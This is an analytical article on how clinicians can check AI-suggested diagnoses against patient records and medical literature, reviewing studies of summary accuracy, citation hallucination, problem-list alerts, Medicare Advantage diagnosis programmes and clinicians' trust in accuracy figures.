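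VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' consensus for up to 92.7% of sentences in summaries written by an LLM, while two individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7%. This comparison favors VeriFact, because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels and is therefore easier to agree with. If each clinician matched the consensus 92% of the time and made mistakes independently, two of them would agree only about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08², treating the label as yes or no). By this rough calculation, VeriFact is about as good as the average clinician, whereas Chung and colleagues suggest it is better. Matching the average clinician is still impressive for software built on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

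Clinicians disagreed most about the statements that matter most to a reviewer, those that at least one of the three marked "Not Supported". Agreement on these was only 31% to 34%. The figure is low partly because of how agreement is calculated. When one clinician objects and the other two don't, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, which gives 33%. So the typical objection seems to have come from only one clinician. A hospital that wants to measure how often its software makes unsupported claims will get different answers from different clinicians.

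VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, even when the two negative labels counted as one (about 79% agreement). The doctors knew things that weren't in the available notes, such as what the patient told them at the bedside. If a patient were new to a hospital and their old records hadn't arrived, VeriFact would likewise mark much of the true history as "Not Addressed". It also checks only what a text contains, so it can't detect that a summary has left out the normal eGFR.

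### When a real passage is poor evidence

A suggested diagnosis can be wrong even when the facts given for it match the record. In *MERLIN-DDx*, Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026) built a training dataset from 10,400 hospital admissions, in which LLMs reason from the admission note to a ranked list of diagnoses and then to ICD codes, the standard disease codes that hospitals use for billing and statistics. Two clinicians on the team then rated the reasons that one of the models had written for 42 of the admissions. With the note beside each reason, they judged separately whether its facts came from the note and whether those facts supported the conclusion.

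At the diagnosis stage, at least 95% of the model's reasons were grounded in the note, and about 92% were both grounded and a sound basis for the diagnosis. At the coding stage, only 67% supported the specific code. Coding is harder because the model had to use information available on arrival to predict the codes that the hospital assigned at discharge. A code can also imply more than the note supports. For example, high blood pressure and breathlessness don't amount to hypertensive heart disease, which has its own code. The 67% figure is also uncertain, because the two raters gave the same verdict on 73% of the coding reasons and their agreement beyond chance was modest (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect).

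The pipeline had an automatic check, which made the model try again until its answer was close enough to the known diagnosis or codes. This did not improve the reasons. The clinicians rated them about the same with and without the check, and the check's scores had almost no relation to whether the clinicians found a reason convincing. A model can evidently reach a correct answer and attach a weak reason to it. (Whether the written reason is what actually produced the answer is a separate problem.)

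The LLM at the Kenyan clinics made some errors of this kind. Agweyu and colleagues found invented or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). In one, the model treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is unremarkable in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. The number itself was correct, so a link to the measurement would have made the mistake look better supported.

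Software can also misreport negative findings. A search for "pneumonia" also finds "no evidence of pneumonia", and if the software cuts the passage short, the doctor sees a mention of the disease where the note had excluded it. The reverse error, adding a negative finding that isn't in the note, is harder to spot. In Kenya, the model's output described a patient as having no signs of dehydration when the note didn't mention hydration. A doctor who relied on that would think someone had checked for dehydration.

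The record itself can also contain errors. Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, so a mistaken diagnosis can appear in twenty notes that all go back to the same source. Software that counts mentions will treat these as twenty pieces of evidence. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact takes whatever is in the record as true, and that an error can remain in older notes after a doctor has corrected it in a newer one. In their example, VeriFact accepted that the man with infected bile ducts had a chronic lung disease partly because a physician's note listed it in his history. That is reasonable support for a summary, but a doctor deciding whether he has the disease would want to find the breathing test that established it.

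AI now writes some of these source notes. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes from three AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the record, and reported 618 verified failures. Once such an error is in the chart, another program can cite it as evidence, with a working link to the note. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) describes a possible defence, a model that compares clinical notes with the tables in the same record. For example, it can check a note's mention of a fast heartbeat against the recorded heart rate. It can't check information that comes only from what the patient said.

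### Notes that the software never read

Software may also leave out the note that would have changed the doctor's mind. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early tool at UC San Diego Health that read only discharge summaries and physicians' notes from emergency and outpatient visits. The tool ran on the first version of GPT-4, and the notes and summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits omitted relevant information. The omissions were mostly in the history of the complaint and the physical examination, where a doctor would look for findings against a diagnosis.

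Newer models can read far more text, but a hospital's software may not give it to them. In 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, an LLM tool that summarises inpatients' records, at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool used an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which seems a little harsh, because many notes in a long hospital record repeat each other, and Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes what is apparently the same product as a summary of recent data and important updates. But a doctor probably can't use such a summary to check whether somebody ruled out a disease three years ago.

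The researchers also built an automatic detector for invented content. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven of the sixty facts in an average summary.

The reliability of the 11.79% figure depends on the detector, which agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts from just five summaries. If about 12% of those facts were also invented, a detector that flagged nothing would still have agreed with the physicians 88% of the time. If all nine disagreements were false alarms, about a quarter of the detector's flags would be wrong. The true rate of invented facts could plausibly be 9% or 15%, and even 9% is too high for a doctor to accept a summary's facts unchecked.

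The tool was also inconsistent. When it generated a summary a second time, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so two doctors looking at the same patient may see different evidence. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking, and even that may be too many given the other results.

### Errors that doctors catch and miss

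If doctors reliably caught these errors, the errors would take time to fix but do little harm. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, summarises a randomised trial in a children's emergency department that gives some idea of which ones they catch. The researchers randomised 153 children to a discharge document assembled from the usual template or one drafted by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers, and analysed 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 LLM drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the record, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

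A likely explanation is that an unsupported statement stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child and doesn't remember anything like it. A wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something that was in the notes with a phrase that sounds equally medical, so the doctor has to recall the original abbreviation to notice the error. The Kenyan model made the same kind of mistake when it expanded "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". That error is easy to notice, but others would look ordinary and could supply the "finding" behind a suggested diagnosis.

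Reviewers found no discrepancies they rated as seriously consequential in either group's final documents. But with only 58 LLM drafts, they could have found none by chance even if one document in every 20 or 25 had a serious error. The trial also didn't test how well doctors check a record they hadn't written, about a patient they had never met.

Clinicians may also check fluent text less carefully. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, residents spent ten minutes with each patient's record and then edited two summaries of the hospital stay, without knowing whether a physician or an LLM had written them. They changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the physicians', although the LLM's summaries contained more invented details. Some of the edits to the physicians' text were probably only tidying, so a low edit rate doesn't show that a summary was accurate or that the residents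 checked it carelessly.

Another problem is that doctors may not judge evidence independently when software has selected it for them. In *One note in three*, a physician reviewed 30 possible errors in scribes' notes without knowing that an automatic panel had accepted 21 of them and rejected nine. The physician judged 29 of the 30 to be real errors, including all nine that the panel had rejected. The panel may have been too strict, or people who are asked to check flags may tend to accept them. The paper acknowledges that its design can't distinguish between these explanations. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models review charts, has a similar weakness. Its clinicians gave their own verdicts after reading three models' reports instead of the patient's record, and the paper acknowledges that such a review isn't truly independent.

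A doctor who checks a suggested diagnosis against a panel of supporting quotations can miss the evidence against it. If the panel for suspected kidney disease shows four low eGFR results, the doctor can confirm that all four are real and never learn about six normal ones. A better display would plot every result on a timeline, show every note that mentions kidney disease (including those that reject it), and list the tests nobody has done.

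### Missing entries on the problem list

Most electronic records have a problem list, a summary of the patient's current and important past diagnoses. These lists are often incomplete, and software can use the rest of the record to propose additions. This is one of the easier uses of suggested diagnoses, because the evidence is often already in the record. A patient with years of high blood sugar results and a prescription for insulin almost certainly has diabetes, even if it is not on the list.

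Wright and colleagues (2012) tested alerts for conditions missing from patients' problem lists in a randomised trial in primary care, reported in *Improving completeness of electronic problem lists through clinical decision support*. They wrote rules for 17 conditions and divided 28 clinical areas into two equal groups. Doctors in one group saw an alert when a patient's data met a rule but the condition was not on the problem list. Over six months, these doctors accepted 41.1% of 17,043 alerts, and their group added 6,277 more of the study conditions than the other group did.

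*A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention to improve problem list completeness* (Wright and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, larger trial, which covered 12 heart, lung and blood diseases at four health systems with three different record systems. Clinicians added the suggested problem in 22.1% of 288,832 opportunities, and the group with the software added 4.6 times as many problems as the control group. The software clearly makes lists more complete, but standard measures of the quality of care did not differ significantly between the groups. One possible reason is that, as with MedGuard in Taiwan, many of the additions were conditions that the doctor already knew about and was treating.

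A wrong diagnosis added to the record can stay there for years. Metformin, for example, is mainly a diabetes drug, but doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome. If a hurried doctor accepts a suggestion of diabetes because of the prescription, the next doctor will see a diagnosis that a colleague apparently made, and other programs will process it as an established diagnosis. This is a good reason to store with the entry the data that triggered the suggestion, who accepted it and when. A later doctor could then see that the only evidence for diabetes was one prescription.

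### When an insurer suggests the diagnosis

In the United States, some suggested diagnoses come from a company that earns more if the doctor agrees. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits. The government pays the plan for each member, and pays more for members with certain recorded diagnoses. The higher payment is meant to stop plans from avoiding sick people. A doctor has to document a chronic disease again each year for it to count toward the payment.

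Insurers and their contractors therefore search claims, prescriptions and test results for members who probably have a disease that nobody has recorded that year. They send the doctor a list of suspected conditions to confirm or reject, on paper or inside the electronic record. The woman with an eGFR of 52 could well be on such a list, because a diagnosis of moderate chronic kidney disease can raise the payment.

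A suggested diagnosis can be reported only if it comes from a visit with an eligible clinician, in person or by video, and that clinician's record supports it. A laboratory result or an entry on a medicines list isn't enough. For outpatients, the national coding rules also forbid coding a disease that the doctor has called "probable" or "suspected". The doctor may record a low eGFR and order another test, but can't report chronic kidney disease until there is enough evidence to diagnose it.

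Insurers argue that these programmes find disease that would otherwise go untreated, and that a complete record helps everyone treating the patient. They also point out that traditional Medicare gives doctors little financial reason to record every chronic condition, so a plan with more diagnoses may simply have better records. Both arguments have some merit, since the problem-list trials confirm that ordinary records miss many diagnoses.

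Critics reply that an insurer gains when a doctor confirms a suspected disease but gains nothing when the doctor removes a false one, so it has little reason to look for normal results that count against its suggestion. In October 2024, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that plans received $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared in no record of care that year except health risk assessments, often done at the patient's home, or chart reviews linked to them. Either the patients didn't have the diseases, or they had them and seemingly got no treatment, and neither possibility fits well with the insurers' account of what the programmes are for.

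The Department of Justice has taken some of these practices to court. It alleged that Kaiser Permanente, which runs both health plans and medical groups, searched patients' histories for possible diagnoses, then pressed doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, sometimes more than a year later and even when the disease had nothing to do with the visit. Kaiser's affiliates agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million and did not admit liability. The government has had less success against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, which it accused of using chart reviews to add diagnoses while ignoring those the reviews didn't support. In March 2025, a court-appointed special master recommended ruling for the company because the government hadn't produced enough evidence that the diagnoses were false. Proving that would have required checking each diagnosis against the patient's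 record.

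## Checking a suggestion against the medical literature

Even when every finding in the record is accurate, the doctor still has to judge whether the findings point to the suggested disease. Most doctors can do this from memory for a common disease but may need to look up a rare one. Some software saves them the search by attaching published studies to its suggestions.

### How doctors check each other's suggestions

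Qian Yang of Cornell University and colleagues developed this idea in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023). To learn how doctors test another doctor's suggestion, they interviewed nine doctors from various specialties and three clinical librarians, who search the literature for hospital staff. According to Newswise, which distributes press releases, doctors who disagree about a patient look for relevant studies and case reports, then consider how good each study is and how closely it fits the case.

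Yang's team built a prototype that imitates this. One side of the screen shows the patient's history and test results, and the other shows the suggested diagnosis or treatment, followed by relevant studies with a short summary of each. GPT-3, an early LLM, found and summarised the studies, and the team wanted it to find evidence against a suggestion as well as for it. Drawing on the literature was unusual at the time. *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021), an earlier proof of concept, noted that research on decision support seldom focused on the literature and increasingly relied on risk models built from patient data.

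The team tried versions of the prototype for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. Doctors found the studies easy to understand and preferred them to an explanation of how the AI worked. Yang gives a good reason for this in an interview, Healio's *Q&A* (2023). Every model makes mistakes, and knowing how a model works seldom helps a doctor tell which patient it is wrong about. Even an AI expert with plenty of time would find that hard, whereas doctors read clinical trials critically as part of their job.

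But these interviews show what doctors liked, not whether they made better decisions. To find out, researchers would have to give doctors a mix of right and wrong suggestions, with and without the studies, and count how many of each they accepted. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, an overview of earlier studies, found that clinicians who trusted the software accepted more of its advice but often couldn't tell its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. If a list of studies makes every suggestion look more convincing, doctors will accept more of the wrong ones too.

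Reading studies also takes time. Emergency doctors told Yang's team that they would want a single short summary of all the evidence, but Yang considers this tricky because the summary could leave out something critical. The tool would probably help most in small hospitals, which don't have librarians to search the literature.

### Four checks on a citation

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source that an AI system cites for a health claim: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. Clinicians checking a suggested diagnosis may also want to ask whether the source is about the right disease, because diseases that doctors confuse tend to have similar literatures.

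Suppose a GP sees a patient with weak hips and shoulders, a dry mouth and constipation. The software suggests Lambert-Eaton syndrome, a rare disease in which the immune system disrupts the signal from nerve to muscle. The GP had been thinking of myasthenia gravis, a better-known disease of the same kind. The software adds that reflexes are weak in Lambert-Eaton but recover after brief exercise, and that about half of patients have small-cell lung cancer. It cites a paper for each claim. (The case is adapted from Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*.)

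The GP or the software can check in seconds that a cited paper exists by looking up its unique number in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. A name and year are much less useful. When Ahmed and colleagues searched for one such reference, "Wolfe et al., 2016", they got more than 600 results.

**Is it about the right disease?** The number might lead to a paper on myasthenia gravis. The paper would look right at a glance because it would discuss muscle weakness, antibodies and nerve tests. But reflexes are usually normal in myasthenia gravis, so a GP who relied on this paper could misinterpret the examination.

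The GP has to read at least the paper's abstract, and often the full text, to find out whether it supports the claim. A paper on Lambert-Eaton may deal only with treatment and never mention reflexes, or it may give a different figure for lung cancer.

Even when a paper is real, relevant and correctly cited, its figures may not apply to the patient. Most people with both Lambert-Eaton syndrome and lung cancer have smoked for years, so if the GP's patient is 30 and has never smoked, the risk of cancer is much lower than the paper's figure of one half.

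### Real papers from the wrong field

Ahmed and colleagues tested how well LLMs do on the simpler of these checks. They used 36 written scenarios, 12 for each of three pairs of diseases that doctors easily confuse. The first pair was myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton. The second was Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy, which are both inherited muscle diseases, but Duchenne progresses faster. The third was Guillain-Barré syndrome and CIDP. In both, the immune system attacks the nerves, but this happens over a few weeks in Guillain-Barré and more slowly in CIDP.

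Four models first answered without any instruction to cite sources. None gave a relevant PubMed number, but this is a weak test because nobody had asked for one. GPT-4.1 gave two PubMed numbers, both for papers in unrelated fields, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3 gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 references by author and year, but the team could not match any of them to a specific paper. The team then told three models to cite a PubMed number for every clinical claim. The table also includes HEG-TKG, the team's own system, which gets its PubMed numbers from a database.

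| | PubMed numbers cited | Relevant field | Unrelated field | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 88 (15.3%) | 455 (78.9%) | 34 (5.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 49 (11.8%) | 331 (79.8%) | 35 (8.4%) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 17 (10.4%) | 135 (82.8%) | 11 (6.7%) |
| HEG-TKG | 203 | 203 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

About 94% of the PubMed ID numbers from Claude Opus 4.6 belonged to a real paper, but only 16% of those papers were relevant. PubMed holds roughly 40 million records and numbers them more or less consecutively, so an invented number in the right range will usually belong to some paper. About 15% of all the numbers led to a relevant paper, which is still far above chance and suggests that the models remember some citations.

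How well a spot check works depends on what the doctor looks at. If a doctor checks only that the numbers in three of Claude Opus's citations lead to papers, all three will pass about 83% of the time (0.941³). If the doctor reads the three titles and can recognise an unrelated field, all three will pass less than 1% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues worry that a doctor may open a paper and not notice that it is about something else. That seems unlikely for a paper in a distant field, but quite possible for one on a closely related disease, especially if the doctor is a GP who has never seen either disease. A busy doctor may also see a row of working links and not open any.

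LLMs that review other LLMs' work can make a similar mistake. The team asked three of them to rate how verifiable the answers were on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave 4.34 to GPT-4.1's answers without sources and 4.59 to HEG-TKG's. When the team also gave them a report of which PubMed numbers existed and what the papers were about, the scores became 1.38 and 4.65. A hospital that wants to check citations automatically should therefore have the software look them up.

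The relevance figures are approximate, because the team classified papers by searching their titles and subject headings for certain words. A paper on screening for small-cell lung cancer could count as unrelated, although it might matter a great deal to someone with Lambert-Eaton. Such misclassifications can't plausibly account for most of the 79%, though. A bigger limitation is that the models had no search tool and had to recall eight-digit numbers, and doctors needn't use them that way. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of citations in neurocritical care, also tested models without retrieval and acknowledges that this does not reflect how an optimised system would perform.

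### Giving the model citations to copy

Ahmed and colleagues designed HEG-TKG so that the model copies PubMed numbers instead of recalling them. The team used LLMs to extract relations between diseases, symptoms, tests and treatments from about 2,000 PubMed abstracts, each with a quotation and its source's PubMed number. Many relations include a time, such as the age at which boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy stop walking. The team combined these relations with facts from curated references such as GeneReviews to make a knowledge graph with 6,316 edges.

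Each edge is graded gold, silver or bronze. Gold edges come from a curated reference, silver edges were found by two models or in two papers, and bronze edges were found by one model in one paper. When a doctor describes a patient, the software retrieves the relevant edges and GPT-4.1 writes an answer from them.

All 203 PubMed numbers in the answers led to papers on neuromuscular disease, which was close to guaranteed because the graph contains little else. However, a neurologist rating the answers noticed that one cited a gold-rated paper on myasthenia of the eye muscles for a claim about recovery from Guillain-Barré, a different disease.

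Another version of GPT-4.1 received passages of text from overlapping sources and gave no verifiable citations. The passages came without PubMed numbers, so the model had none to copy. The comparison therefore can't establish Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that traceability requires a graph. A much simpler system that printed the PubMed number above each passage might have done as well.

The team also describes HEG-TKG's answers as 100% verifiable, although only 37% of their claims had a PubMed number beside them. The team argues that a doctor can trace the rest through a stored list of the evidence behind each answer, but that list has 181 edges on average, and few doctors would search it for one claim. The model was also instructed to add its own clinical knowledge where the graph had gaps, so some claims may have no source in the list.

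The team had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims with the abstracts of the papers cited for them. The abstract directly supported 106 of the claims (53%) and contradicted two. One of the contradicted claims was that about 6% of patients with myasthenia have a particular antibody, while the paper's figure was 4.2%. The other 92 abstracts neither stated nor contradicted the claim. The paper's summary reports this as "99% claim-support agreement", which is misleading because it counts an abstract that doesn't mention the claim as support for it. Many of the 92 papers probably support the claim in their full text, but others may not, since the two citations to the misplaced myasthenia paper were among the 92. The true rate of support could be anywhere from 53% to 99%.

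None of the seven gold-rated claims in this audit had direct support in the abstract, while 67% of the bronze-rated claims did. Most of the gold-rated claims cited a long Duchenne care guideline, whose abstract describes the guideline's scope but doesn't give its recommendations. A doctor who opens the best-rated source may therefore have to find and read the full document, while a small study often gives its main result in the abstract.

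If 37% of claims have a citation, and the abstract supports about half of those, a doctor can confirm roughly one claim in five by clicking a link and reading an abstract. That is still much better than an answer with no sources. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a typical answer from an ordinary LLM contains 28 claims, which would take about 70 minutes to check by hand, and that HEG-TKG cuts this by 50% to 64%, to between 25 and 35 minutes. That is still too long for the 15-minute consultation they have in mind, so a doctor would have to choose which claims to check, and should probably choose those that distinguish the suggested disease from the most likely alternative.

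Three neurologists at one German hospital rated answers from HEG-TKG and from GPT-4.1 alone, without being told which was which. They rated HEG-TKG higher for verifiability, by 1.65, 1.30 and 0.67 points on a five-point scale. The smallest difference came from a trainee, who marked HEG-TKG down for citing facts that any specialist knows. None of the three found a significant difference in the answers' completeness or in how safe they would be for a non-specialist to follow.

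These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The scale measured whether each claim could be traced to a published source, so answers with PubMed numbers were bound to score higher, and those numbers probably revealed which system had written each answer. All three raters also co-wrote the paper, and one of them had helped to refine 22 of the 36 scenarios. The ratings confirm that neurologists notice and value citations, but the study didn't test whether citations helped anyone reach the right diagnosis.

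The team also planted 15 false statements in the evidence that HEG-TKG gave to the model. The model replaced 12 with the correct statement, mixed true and false in one, and repeated the other two, which were both about treatment. One of those two was that corticosteroids make Duchenne worse, when they are a standard treatment for it. Ahmed and colleagues see the 12 correct answers as a safety net. But those answers also show that the model sometimes draws on its training instead of the evidence it is given, so a PubMed number beside a claim does not guarantee that the claim came from that paper.

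### Models that search

Most doctors who want sources from an LLM would now let it search, which largely solves the problem of invented papers but does less to ensure that the papers support the claims. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether sources support the claims in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, using a program called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's website, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people put medical questions to doctors. Five models answered them and listed their sources. The program then split each answer into statements and had GPT-4 check every statement against every source. On a sample of 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4's verdict matched the majority verdict of three doctors 88% of the time.

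When GPT-4 could search the web, 99% of its links worked, but the sources it cited supported only 69% of its statements, and only 54% of its answers had support for every statement. Without search, 69% of its links worked and its sources supported 42% of its statements. Gemini Pro did worst of the five models, with sources supporting 14% of its statements.

These figures make search look a little worse than it was, because GPT-4 with search gave no source in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for one. If those answers contained as many statements as the others, about 87% of the statements in the answers with sources had support. A missing source is also less dangerous than a misleading one, because the doctor can see that it's missing.

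GPT-4 with search supported every statement in almost 80% of its answers to questions from the Mayo Clinic's pages, but in only about 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit. The Mayo Clinic questions could often be answered from a single page, while the Reddit questions were open-ended and needed several sources. A question about a real patient with several possible diagnoses is probably more like the Reddit questions.

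The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models and gives nearly the same result for a newer one. When GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. All of these models are now well out of date, and today's may do much better, but searching more will not necessarily make their citations more accurate. OpenTrain AI, a site that catalogues AI research, summarises a 2026 study in which two leading models wrote reports from web searches on subjects outside medicine. As the number of tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the accuracy of the cited facts fell by about 42% on average. Perhaps the models mixed up their sources more often as they collected more.

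One remedy is to check each claim separately after the model has written its answer, as VeriFact does with patients' records. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes this for medical questions because answers based on retrieved text can still contain false statements. People can do this too, but slowly. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers needed 10 to 60 minutes per evidence review to assess and fact-check the LLMs' answers.

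DeepRare, a system for rare diseases, does much better on citations. It uses LLMs with more than 40 tools and knowledge sources. It accepts notes, standardised symptom terms and genetic results, and returns a ranked list of diagnoses with references. According to RARE Daily, a news service for the rare disease community, ten senior physicians reviewed 180 cases and judged 95.4% of the cited evidence to be reliable and directly relevant. Some of the errors were realistic links to pages that didn't exist. Others occurred because DeepRare chose the wrong disease and cited papers about it.

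The 95.4% isn't directly comparable with SourceCheckup's 69%, because the physicians rated references as a whole while SourceCheckup tested individual statements. The 95.4% also gives a doctor little reason to believe that the diagnosis is right. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), the paper on DeepRare, reports that in tests that used standardised symptom terms, the correct disease came first on the list in an average of 57% of cases. That is a good result across thousands of rare diseases. But unless the 180 reviewed cases were much easier than the rest, many of DeepRare's wrong first choices must have come with references that the physicians accepted.

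DeepRare's wide coverage also doesn't show how well it works for any one group of diseases. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* points out that DeepRare's published study is not a clinical validation for these diseases, and recommends that for now such systems find evidence and rank possibilities but not make the diagnosis.

### When a good citation is weak evidence

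A paper can pass every check and still do little to make a diagnosis more likely. Medical papers often report a symptom's sensitivity, which is the share of patients with a disease who have that symptom. As with software's flags, a high sensitivity can go with a very low predictive value when the disease is rare. Lambert-Eaton affects roughly three people in a million. If 80% of them have a dry mouth, as do 10% of all adults, then only about one in 40,000 adults with a dry mouth has Lambert-Eaton. The muscle weakness and the change in reflexes raise the odds a great deal, but a paper showing that dry mouth is common in Lambert-Eaton adds very little. Software that searches only for links between a patient's symptoms and its own suggestion can find such papers for almost any disease, so it should also search for the best alternative explanation, such as a medicine that causes dry mouth.

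There may be few papers on a rare disease. Even for the six diseases that Ahmed and colleagues chose, 89% of the evidence their software retrieved was bronze, meaning it came from one model's reading of one paper. They acknowledge that they have not shown the system works for diseases with far fewer publications. Much of what doctors know about the very rarest diseases comes from reports of single patients, and authors are more likely to write up an unusual patient than a typical one. Such a report can show that a disease sometimes causes certain symptoms, which may be enough to justify a test, but it can't show how often. A search that finds nothing is not good evidence against the diagnosis.

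Studies can also mislead when their patients differ from the one in the clinic. In SourceCheckup, about 90% of the links went to American websites, which may reflect American patients and standards of care. A doctor in Nairobi has to rule out different common diseases and often has different tests available. Trials also tend to leave out patients who are very old or have several illnesses, whose symptoms are the hardest to attribute to one disease.

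Finally, the paper itself may be unsound. Ahmed and colleagues describe an investigation that identified 124 peer-reviewed studies of models for predicting disease, all based on public datasets of unverified origin with signs of partial fabrication. Three of the models had entered clinical practice, and review articles had cited the studies widely. A doctor who looked up one of these studies would have found a real paper on the right disease that supported the claim, with no indication that the patient data might be fabricated.

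## Accuracy figures, confidence scores and explanations

Few doctors have time to check every suggestion against the full record and the literature, so they also ask how often the tool is right and how it arrived at a particular diagnosis. Good answers could help them decide which suggestions to check carefully.

### What clinicians ask about a tool

For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that uses Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a program for chest X-rays. The software labels each X-ray normal or abnormal and adds a heat map of suspicious areas. Doctors could act on a normal result straight away. Radiologists still read every X-ray, starting with the ones labelled abnormal.

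One doctor wanted to judge the program like any other medical test, and asked for its sensitivity, its specificity and the "gold standard" behind those figures. The gold standard, or reference standard, is the method used to determine whether a patient really has the disease. It matters because researchers who use radiologists' reports as the standard will count the program as right whenever it repeats a radiologist's mistake.

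Other doctors relied on experience, and trusted the program more when it agreed with their own reading or the radiologist's. They complained that it flagged too much, and that it couldn't compare an X-ray with earlier ones or discuss the patient as a radiologist could. The heat map helped when it marked a single abnormality, but one doctor couldn't make a decision from it when the whole image lit up.

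*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. All of them rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Three-quarters would trust it for a stable ward patient, but 44% would for a critically ill one.

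The researchers also showed mock alerts to 11 clinicians. Seven preferred a full explanation with a link to the supporting study over a short recommendation, and two wanted a short message with the link. The sample was small, and the alerts concerned the choice of intravenous fluid, not a diagnosis. The survey also measured what increases trust, which is useful only if trust rises more for right suggestions than for wrong ones.

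Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, looked at which parts of an LLM's reasoning physicians value. Six LLMs and several doctors worked through nine cases, questioning a simulated patient and then giving a diagnosis, their reasons and a treatment plan. Another 37 physicians ranked the results and scored them on seven qualities. A statistical model then estimated how strongly each score influenced the ranking:

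| Quality | Weight in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Clinical acceptability | 0.58 |
| Logic of the questions asked | 0.44 |
| Accuracy of the diagnosis | 0.36 |
| Soundness of the reasoning | 0.33 |
| Completeness of the treatment | 0.26 |
| Completeness of the diagnosis | 0.23 |
| Appropriateness of the treatment | 0.18 |

The gap between the weights for good questions and for the right diagnosis is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that physicians care more about good questions. Clinical acceptability is an overall judgement, so it was almost bound to match the overall ranking. The scores for accuracy and reasoning also rose and fell together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. In an earlier round of interviews, physicians said that a correct diagnosis mattered most.

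The physicians could also see a reference diagnosis beside each answer. A doctor with a real patient doesn't have one and has to use the quality of the reasoning as a clue to whether the diagnosis is right.

### What the Singapore figures could tell a doctor

The Singapore clinic did give its doctors accuracy figures. Before the launch, its team lowered the program's threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal so it would miss fewer abnormalities. At the new threshold, the program had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. It was right about 76.7% of the X-rays it called abnormal (the positive predictive value) and 91.3% of those it called normal (the negative predictive value).

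One doctor recalled from a briefing that the sensitivity was high, and took this as reassurance that an X-ray labelled normal probably was normal. But that depends on the negative predictive value, which changes with how common abnormal X-rays are. The four published figures fit together only if about half of the X-rays in the test were abnormal. With the same sensitivity and specificity, other shares would give these results:

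| Share of X-rays that are abnormal | Labelled abnormal | "Abnormal" labels that are right | "Normal" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 45% | 98% |
| 50% | 61% | 77% | 91% |
| 64% | 70% | 85% | 86% |

In ten weeks of use, the program labelled 410 of 587 X-rays abnormal, or 70%. If it performed as it had in the test, about 64% of the clinic's X-rays were abnormal, and roughly one in seven of those it labelled normal was actually abnormal. Or fewer may have been abnormal and its specificity much lower than in the test. If only 20% were abnormal, for example, specificity would have to be around 36% for the program to label 70% abnormal. The doctors' complaints about overcalling fit this second explanation a little better, but only a comparison with the radiologists' reports could show which is right.

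*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists questions that would catch this kind of problem, including whether the study included patients like theirs, how it defined the condition that the model predicts, and what happens when the model is wrong. For a chest X-ray program, the definition of "abnormal" could change every figure in the table. An old scar on the lung is abnormal, but few doctors would keep a patient waiting because of it.

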